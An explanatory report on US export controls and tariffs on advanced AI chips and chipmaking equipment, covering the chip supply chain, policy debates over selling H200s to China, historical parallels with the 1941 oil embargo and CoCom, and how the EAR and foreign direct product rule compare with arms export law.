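# Export controls and tariffs on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, compared with controls on fighter jets and missiles

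## What are advanced chips, and who makes them?

An advanced AI chip is a processor that trains or runs large artificial intelligence models and is fast enough to fall under United States export rules. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first developed to draw images on screens. The US government restricts who may buy these chips and the machines that make them. Since January 15, 2026, it has also charged a tariff on imports of some of the chips. That month, a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block major arms sales. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, traces the bill's procedure directly to the law on weapons exports, which covers fighter jets and missiles. How well the comparison between chips and weapons fits depends largely on what the chips do and how few firms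 can make them.

### Training, inference and memory

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips repeatedly run examples from a huge dataset through the model, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and adjust the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, without changing the weights. Both tasks consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that do not depend on each other. A GPU does thousands of these calculations at once, while the central processor of an ordinary computer does a few at a time, each very fast.

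Fast arithmetic is of little use without fast memory, because the chip has to fetch the weights before it can multiply anything. Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes, the chip needs all of them to produce each word of an answer, and its memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then read through the model 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 words a second. Doubling the arithmetic speed changes nothing here, while doubling the memory speed doubles the output. (Operators soften the limit by answering many users on each pass through the weights.)

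The industry's remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips mounted right beside the processor and linked to it by a great many short connections. Designers keep adding more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on its older H200, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time. The H100, the Nvidia GPU that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, performs at best about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep one H100 busy for around 1,600 years. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take six days at full speed, but some weeks in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. A large model also does not fit in any one chip's memory,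 so each chip holds part of the model and constantly passes results to other chips. This is a strong reason to put all the chips in one place and connect them with very fast links.

AI data centers have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest one held about 100,000 "H100-equivalents" of computing power in September 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so real performance can differ.

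### From design to data center

Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival in GPUs, design chips but own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For advanced AI chips, that foundry is almost always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

One advanced chip is Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024. TSMC builds its circuits on a 12-inch disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. Epoch AI estimates that each wafer costs about $17,000. Each B200 needs two dies of about 800 square millimeters each. That is very large for a chip, and larger dies are more likely to be ruined by a flaw. Epoch AI's central guess is that 60% of these dies work.

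SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each B200 uses 192 gigabytes of it. TSMC then joins the dies and memory stacks using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which places them side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because the good dies and memory in a failed package are lost. Epoch AI assumes that somewhere between 5% and 35% of packages fail.

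The processor dies are one of the cheaper parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the production cost to high-bandwidth memory, $1,100 to packaging and less than 15% to the dies. It also implies that Nvidia keeps around 80% of the chip's selling price as gross margin, before research and other overheads, so a government that blocks exports of the chip is stopping very profitable sales.

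From there the chips go into servers, which go into data centers. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### The machines

A chip factory uses light to draw circuits on a wafer. It coats the wafer with a material that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto it. Other machines etch that pattern into the surface, add new material and check for faults. The cycle then repeats for the next layer.

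Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, or billionths of a meter. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds them. A current EUV machine costs roughly $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The newest type costs about $380 million, arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

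Chipmakers that use EUV still use DUV as well. The industry names each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometers, where a smaller number means denser circuits (the label no longer matches any one dimension on the chip). Even in its 3-nanometer generation, TSMC uses EUV for only a few critical layers and DUV for most of the rest. A factory can also use DUV to make finer features than a single exposure allows, by building up one layer from several coarser exposures. This takes more time and creates more waste. At 7 nanometers, DUV requires up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese foundry SMIC used this method to make a 7-nanometer phone chip for Huawei, though it is doubtful whether enough of the chips on each wafer work.

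Four other companies supply much of the remaining equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Applied Materials is best known for machines that deposit thin films, and Lam Research for etching machines. KLA makes inspection tools. Tokyo Electron leads in machines that coat wafers before exposure and develop them afterward. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, these four and ASML were the world's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment in 2025, when the market was worth $136.2 billion.

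### Where buyers have no ready substitute

The table gives the latest shares for each stage. The foundry figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, and the memory figures come from the same firm's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The packaging row uses Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and the design row uses Epoch AI's separate tally of the computing power in AI chips from all the major designers.

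| Stage | Main suppliers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia over 60% of computing power; Google and Amazon much of the rest | To January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Foundries, all types of chip | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, essentially all | 2024–2025 | Epoch AI |
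| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| All lithography | ASML about 83% | 2025 | Tom's Hardware |

Nvidia is easier to replace than its share suggests. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. But TSMC makes the processor dies for Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to one of these rivals still depends on TSMC.

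TSMC's 75% share understates its position, because the figure includes older and simpler chips that many foundries can make. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers, according to Epoch AI. The strongest evidence against its dominance is that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were processors for laptops and phones. Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still has to raise the proportion of its chips that work before it can win many advanced orders, and Samsung's share of the foundry market has been slipping. Two other firms can therefore make chips this advanced, but neither could take over TSMC's AI business at short notice.

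Memory buyers have a little more choice. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to mid-2026, and the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in sales against $7.6 billion, as Kwon reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Buyers can use one firm's offer to bargain with another, at least when the firms have unsold supply. No firm outside the three is a sizable supplier. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had 10% of the world market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, in the second quarter of 2026, but it does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM figures.

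An input with a dominant supplier is not always the one in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so when they wanted more, they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. They have few other buyers to outbid for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, because AI chips already use almost all of the output. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. A shortage of HBM then became the constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027.

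In DUV lithography, ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China, according to the news report *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*. ASML has no competitors in EUV lithography. Canon sells a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer mechanically, for $15 million to $20 million. According to Tom's Hardware, it handles less than half as many wafers an hour as an EUV machine and aligns layers less precisely, and no major foundry has committed to using it to mass-produce processors.

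Nearly all of these firms are in the United States or countries friendly to it, which gives Washington its leverage. China has counterparts at several stages. Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend AI chips. SMIC is China's largest foundry and the third largest in the world by revenue. Cambricon, a smaller company that designs AI chips, has gained market share in China while American chips were hard to get. Their output still falls well short of Chinese demand.

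### Export controls and tariffs

Governments can intervene in this chain when goods leave a country or when they enter one. An export control forbids a company to send an item to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a license. If the government refuses the license, the buyer cannot lawfully get the chip at any price. American controls can also cover chips made abroad, such as one that a factory in Taiwan makes with US technology and ships straight to China.

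A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country. The importer pays it to customs, and the goods come in. Tariffs raise money and give companies a reason to manufacture at home. President Trump relied on the second purpose in his proclamation of January 14, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation says that the United States consumes roughly a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. It puts a 25% duty on certain advanced AI chips, with many exemptions, including chips for data centers, research, startups and public bodies in the United States.

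The same chip can be subject to both an export control and a tariff. Nvidia's H200 is made in Taiwan, and under the January 2026 policy, the Commerce Department must license its export to a Chinese company. The US Treasury also collects a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China, as Khawam describes. Paying the tariff does not remove the need for a license. An H200 going to a data center in Texas requires no license and is not subject to the tariff.

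## Why is chip supply treated as a source of military power, as oil was?

When the Commerce Department refuses a license for an H200, Nvidia loses a profitable sale and the Treasury loses its 25%. The case for refusing anyway has four steps:

1. Computing power limits how capable a country's AI can be.
2. More capable AI makes a country stronger, militarily and economically.
3. A few companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply of advanced computing power.
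4. The United States and its allies can therefore withhold it from a rival.

The steps in the argument need not be perfectly true, since a ban can still slow a rival down even if some banned goods get through. But if any step is badly wrong, the United States is giving up the sales for very little benefit.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the policy its best-known wording on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He dropped that approach for foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). A sliding scale lets an American company sell an old chip once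 a better one is out, whereas Sullivan's standard depends on whether the chip is better than anything the buyer already has, regardless of its age.

### Does computing power limit AI?

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, thinks a lack of chips is the main thing holding China back. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), his January 14 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he grants that China has brilliant engineers, plenty of data, subsidized power plants and clever apps, but he calls chips the "central bottleneck."

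His best evidence comes from Chinese scientists who had spoken at a Tsinghua University conference four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the gap in computing power. Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at Tencent, said production capacity was the main bottleneck. Both deal with the shortage daily and have little to gain by exaggerating it, except perhaps more help from their government.

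One objection is that better algorithms can replace chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, crediting algorithms with most of the advances in AI and describing China's large number of researchers as its fundamental advantage.

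Suppose a certain model takes eight units of computing power to train today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. A country with eight units can train the model now, while a country with one unit has to wait three years. If the requirement fell tenfold a year instead, the wait would be about eleven months. In either case, the country with less computing power can eventually train the model, but by then the other country has used the same algorithms on eight times as much hardware to train a better one. Better algorithms therefore shorten the delay that a chip shortage causes but do not remove it. The value of a one- to three-year delay depends on what the leading country can do in that time.

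Huang also told Patel that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has abundant electricity. That is true of any single data center, but China can make only a limited number of chips. Patel pressed Huang on this, pointing out that SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometers and that older memory feeds data to the processors much more slowly. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, and gave no further figures.

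### Does better AI make a country stronger?

Chips have mattered in war for half a century. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a bridge at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam that had survived hundreds of American bombs. In 1972, American planes hit it with laser-guided bombs that used very simple electronics. The Pentagon later built a strategy on such weapons, hoping their accuracy would offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers.

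Pottinger expects AI to have much wider effects, including on nuclear weapons, intelligence, cyberattacks, drones, electronic warfare, biological weapons and military planning. The White House also linked advanced computing to military power in its AI plan, before it loosened the rules. The economist Oren Cass, testifying alongside Pottinger, opened by claiming that advanced computing power enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities" and that the United States should deny it to adversaries. He then admitted he had copied the passage from that plan.

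According to New Kerala's *US Lawmakers*, Pottinger argues that the United States can't sell chips to Chinese companies and refuse only the army, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" leaves no separate civilian sector. Sullivan says much the same in a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*. American officials faced a similar problem during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western controls on the Soviet bloc, describes a 1976 Pentagon report that recommended restricting even ordinary commercial computers, because their use would make Soviet society readier to exploit advanced technology. This reasoning has no natural limit, because almost anything that helps a country's economy also helps its army a little.

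The weakness in this step is that it does not show how large the effect is. Pottinger names many military uses for chips, but he does not estimate how much another 100,000 would add to any of them. Sullivan boasted in 2022 that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. That shows the sanctions hurt Russia, but also that a good deal of military equipment works with dishwasher chips. The case for denying chips therefore has to depend on the large models that advanced chips train and run, and much less on the electronics inside a weapon.

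Economic strength is even harder to link to the best chips. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries gain most by using a technology across the whole economy, regardless of who invents it first. The group also argues that in the 2026 war with Iran, faster chips and better intelligence neither made Iran's government surrender nor kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

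Some officials also favored denial because they believed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, was close, and that whoever built it first would keep the lead. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell judged in 2025 that this bet was failing. His doubts about the pace of AI now look misplaced. In April 2026, Patel asked Huang about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown security flaws in software, and what would follow if a Chinese company built such a model first. "It's not good," Huang answered. The two sides now agree that the most capable models matter for security, at least in cyberattacks.

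### Who controls the supply?

The best account of how a supplier becomes a source of power is *Weaponised interdependence*, by Farrell and his colleague Abraham Newman (2019). The paper starts from the fact that global business tends to run through a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, large operators have lower costs, and switching is expensive. Nobody designs these hubs as weapons, but a government with legal authority over one can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

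A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Washington and its allies had both for SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, so they could cut off a country's banks. On the internet, American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data from technology companies but had no legal means of making those companies shut other countries out.

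Advanced chips meet both conditions fairly well. TSMC and ASML have almost no rivals, and American export law applies to foreign-made chips. Edward Fishman, also writing in *Foreign Affairs*, says a chokepoint requires a near monopoly and gives Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the AI chip market as an example. Epoch AI's figure, which also counts the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, is much lower, so TSMC is the better example.

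But the hubs that are hardest to replace are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments have their own interests. Pottinger complains that Dutch and Japanese firms can still sell China equipment and service that American firms cannot. China has hubs too, and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. According to CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence*, Beijing threatened in 2025 to withhold them and got Washington to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. Chips may well be the stronger chokepoint, but Washington has to consider Chinese retaliation before using it.

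### Can the suppliers hold it back?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of technology that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reviews the results. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's side of the effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was assessing his own work, however, and the CIA found soon afterward that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

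The most famous breach became public in 1987. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, around the time that Soviet submarines acquired much quieter propellers.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies, by contrast, absorb foreign technology and improve on it. The Soviet threat was also clearer to the allies than the Chinese one is, and they traded far less with Moscow than they now do with Beijing. These differences suggest that controls on China will leak more and achieve less than CoCom did.

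A control on EUV machines, though, is easier to run than CoCom's broad controls were, as long as it stays narrow. CoCom covered everything from trucks to telephone exchanges, most of which many countries could make, while only one company makes EUV machines.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the H200 decision in a December radio interview, *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), giving two main reasons for selling China what he calls lagging chips.

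- **Money.** Every Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei, which would otherwise use its protected home market to grow and then export cheap chips around the world.
- **Software.** Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with a set of tools called CUDA. Sacks says that China has several hundred thousand AI developers who would rather stay with those tools. If they have to move to Huawei, they will build up Huawei's software instead.

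Nvidia adds that the sales pay for American research. According to Fortune (2025), Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that he could not imagine a policymaker thinking that was a good idea. The Internet Governance Project argues more generally that revenue from world markets pays for the research and talent that produce the next generation of chips.

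The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. A company with idle capacity earns more by selling to China. But high-bandwidth memory is scarce, and a stack used in a chip for Alibaba cannot go into one for Microsoft. While the shortage lasts, many sales to China will replace other sales, so they will add little money for research, and the government's cut reduces that amount further. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that taking a share of Nvidia's revenue works against the White House's own purpose if revenue helps chip companies advance.

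The software argument is harder to settle. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a determined company can switch. He added that years of buying Teslas and iPhones had not stopped China from building its own electric cars and smartphones. Huang replied that computing is different from cars, and that switching takes "a lot of work." Patel is probably right about large laboratories, which can pay engineers to move their models to another chip, and Huang about small companies, which use whatever works without modification.

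The strongest objection is that Beijing does not intend to become dependent on imported chips. Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in January 2026 that the purpose of importing is "to catch up better." China had put an estimated $145 billion into the industry since 2014 and set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. One speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast on China and technology, predicted that Chinese companies would drop Nvidia within days or weeks once Huawei caught up. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026), where Pottinger works, argues that the imports only give China more time to switch to its own chips.

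Sacks conceded much of this in the same interview, saying that Beijing wants to be "semiconductor independent" and seemed set to refuse the chips. By March 2026, Beijing had let some companies buy them, reportedly on condition that they also buy Chinese ones, as Khawam describes. This arrangement gives China the computing power and keeps Huawei in business.

American pressure contributed to China's drive for independence. Farrell and Newman report that when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, in 2018, Beijing appears to have rethought its whole reliance on foreign chips. Resuming sales cannot undo that, because Chinese officials now know what Washington can do and have seen it change its mind several times.

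Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the US government and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, opposes the policy of selling chips to China for a different reason. The January 2026 rule on H200s requires exporters to certify, among other things, that Chinese buyers will keep the military from using the chips. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he notes that the likeliest buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, and that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove a certification false. The rule will block most sales unless officials apply it loosely, in which case it protects nothing. He concludes that no policy can be permissive, workable, enforceable and protective of national security at once, and that the United States should deny China all AI chips.

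McGuire is convincing on military use, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also finds the licensing terms hard to audit. Congress is considering a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are. A location check might reveal that a chip had left Tencent's data center, but not that an army unit was renting time on it. Some chips would get through a total ban too, but it would be easier to enforce, because any new American AI chip in China would be a violation.

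But McGuire's argument does not fully answer Sacks's. Sacks argues that China's dependence is worth more to the United States than the computing power is to China. That argument does not rely on keeping the chips from the Chinese military, so it would hold even if every certification were false. Accepting it, though, means accepting some military use, which the rule's own conditions were supposed to prevent.

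### Oil runs out, chips fall behind

Chips are often compared to oil. Sacks, for example, compared China's wish to make its own chips with America's old wish for energy independence. The comparison works best for strategy, because armies and economies need both chips and oil, and a country that cannot produce enough of either has to worry about its suppliers.

Chips have little in common with oil physically. Oil is used up when it is burned, so a country that loses its supply can calculate how soon it will run out. A chip runs for years, so if Nvidia stopped all sales to China tomorrow, every chip already there would keep working, but would fall behind as other countries installed newer ones.

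Selling chips to China gives Washington less leverage than Sacks's talk of dependence suggests, because the chips keep working after they are sold. A bank needs SWIFT to carry its messages every day, so disconnecting the bank would stop it from working. But once a chip is in a Chinese server, the seller can threaten to withhold little except repairs, software updates and the next model.

Oil also comes from many countries, and traders can resell it easily. Farrell and Newman use the oil market as their example of a market with "no single point of control." Miller similarly notes in *Chip War* that the OPEC countries' share of world oil production, about 40%, is small compared with the shares that a few companies hold in chipmaking. A smuggler can resell chips too, but the buyer needs suitable servers, networking and software. However, a Chinese company can get around a chip embargo in a way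 that isn't possible with oil, by renting computing power in a data center abroad and getting the results over the internet without importing anything. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "a path of least resistance."

Advanced chips are therefore a much stronger chokepoint than oil is today. They are closer to oil in 1941, when the United States produced well over half of the world's supply.

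### The 1941 embargo

Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and some of that oil fueled its war in China, which had begun in 1937. In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the British and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's money in the United States. The freeze worked as an oil embargo, though it was not formally one. Japan could still apply for licenses to buy oil and for dollars to pay for it, but officials never released the dollars, and the tankers left empty. Britain and the Dutch colonial government joined the freeze.

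Japan had less than two years' worth of oil in storage. Its leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and to cripple the American fleet that might stop them. They attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

Historians disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argue that officials, chiefly Dean Acheson at the State Department, turned a flexible measure into a total cutoff. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks Roosevelt wanted a hard line, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while Germany was invading it. The dispute matters for chip controls because a rule that calls for reviewing each license application can also become a ban, or allow sales freely, depending on the officials who apply it.

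Scholars also disagree about whether the embargo caused the war. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* gives great weight to Japanese leaders' fear of losing access to trade and resources. A country that expects to be cut off and grow weaker has a reason to fight while it still can. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) starts much earlier, with army officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan had to become self-sufficient, and whose search for resources led to war in China and then with the West. If Barnhart is right, the embargo affected when the war came more than whether it came, and further sales would have supplied a navy that was going to fight anyway.

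Supporters of denial can side with Barnhart and argue that China, like Japan, was seeking self-sufficiency long before the cutoff, while opponents can side with Copeland. A chip cutoff is somewhat less alarming than an oil cutoff, because Japan's reserves shrank every month, whereas China's existing data centers will keep running. But Copeland's argument is about expected decline, and a country can decline without running out of anything. If Beijing comes to believe that AI will decide the military balance, falling steadily behind could look as dangerous as running out of oil. This is awkward for supporters of denial, because arguing that AI is decisive also gives China more reason to fear being without it.

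China would gain much less by seizing Taiwan's chip factories than Japan did by seizing oil fields. Retreating Dutch and British crews wrecked the oil wells, but Japan had restored much of the output by 1943. TSMC's factories depend on machines, parts, software and chemicals from the same countries that would be cutting China off, and they would probably stop within months. A war over Taiwan could, however, deprive everyone else of the chips. On another episode of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the host, Jordan Schneider, raised this as an argument for selling advanced chips to China, because a China that relies on chips from TSMC has more to lose if the factories stop. The added deterrent is probably modest, since China would lose TSMC's many ordinary chips in any case.

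## Which laws govern chip exports, and which govern jets and missiles?

Two laws divide control of sensitive American exports between two departments. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (AECA), the State Department decides who may buy weapons. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department decides who may buy dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An F-35 fighter falls under the AECA, while an Nvidia H200 chip falls under ECRA, even if an army would find it useful, because Nvidia designed it for ordinary data centers.

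Congress can move goods from one system to the other. According to Khawam, it feared that technology was leaking to China, so in the defense act for fiscal year 1999 it reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" and put the State Department in charge of them. A later act let most of the satellites return to Commerce but kept the ban on sending them to China.

### How Commerce controls a chip

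ECRA authorizes controls on exports, on reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and on transfers between users inside a foreign country. Its stated aim is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out the detailed rules. BIS also issues licenses after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. An exporter may need a license because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it.

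The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number. AI chips are 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical products (D is for software and E for technical know-how). Computers built around these chips are 4A090. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also lists entries ending in ".z" for products from other parts of the list, such as encryption equipment, that meet the performance thresholds for AI chips. Goods not on the list go into a class called EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a license.

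BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, though American companies operating there can qualify for an exclusion. BIS drew up two of the three groups with weapons in mind. D:4 lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under an American arms embargo. The United Arab Emirates needs licenses for AI chips largely because it is on the missile list.

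The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whom American officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send them controlled goods, and often ordinary goods too. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to firms at least half owned by listed companies, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS suspended the change about six weeks later, during a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to January 10, 2027.

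AI chips come under a stricter rule, which requires a license for exports to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever the company itself operates. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that is not itself on the Entity List can generally buy American laptops without a license but needs one for H200s. Exporters became unsure of this requirement after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that had moved the requirement to a different part of the EAR. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still stood. BIS (2026) added that data centers did not have to stop using the chips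 they already had.

End-use rules apply when the exporter knows what the buyer intends, and under the EAR "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. These rules have long covered nuclear weapons, missiles and, for some countries, any military use. The November 2026 rule adds data centers that provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, with a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

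Under the EAR, U.S. citizens, permanent residents and companies may also need a license to help with certain foreign projects, even if no American product is involved. BIS applied this requirement mainly to weapons of mass destruction until October 2022, when it extended it to advanced chip factories in China. American engineers working for Chinese chip companies then had to stop or apply for a license.

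BIS can change all of these rules quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and consider public comments before they finish it, but section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales to China possible, took effect on the day it appeared. The November 2026 rule also took effect at once, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment on it. Section 1762 also bars the usual court challenges to agency rules, although a company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

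Speed is useful because a buyer who sees a draft ban will stockpile before it takes effect. Speed also makes the policy easy to reverse and gives few people a say in it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it.

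### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's processor dies in Taiwan. American law can apply in two ways to a chip shipped from there to Shanghai, even if the chip never enters the United States.

The de minimis rule applies the EAR to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran. For example, a $1 million machine that a German company builds for a Chinese customer is covered if it contains $300,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $200,000. BIS sets the share at zero for some sensitive items. This rule would miss many AI chips, because a chip can depend completely on American machines without containing any American parts.

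The foreign direct product rule is based on how a product is made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) contains several versions of it, and BIS has added others since. The version for AI chips works as follows:

1. The chip must meet the description in 3A090 or a related entry.
2. It must also have an American origin of a particular kind. Either it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is such a product.
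3. If both are true, the chip is subject to the EAR, and the exporter must work out whether its destination, user or use requires a license.

A "major component" means equipment that is essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine can be enough to bring a chip under the rule. TSMC's factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. An AI chip that TSMC makes is therefore subject to the EAR even if a Chinese company designed it without American help. In 2024, the rule applied only to chips bound for certain countries or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It now applies to chips bound for any country, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps this scope.

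An H200 shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese company's data center in Tokyo is subject to the EAR but does not need a license, while one shipped to Shanghai does. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and it still presumes that it will deny a license for a shipment straight from Taiwan to China. In practice, H200s for Chinese buyers have to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples of each shipment and customs can collect the tariff.

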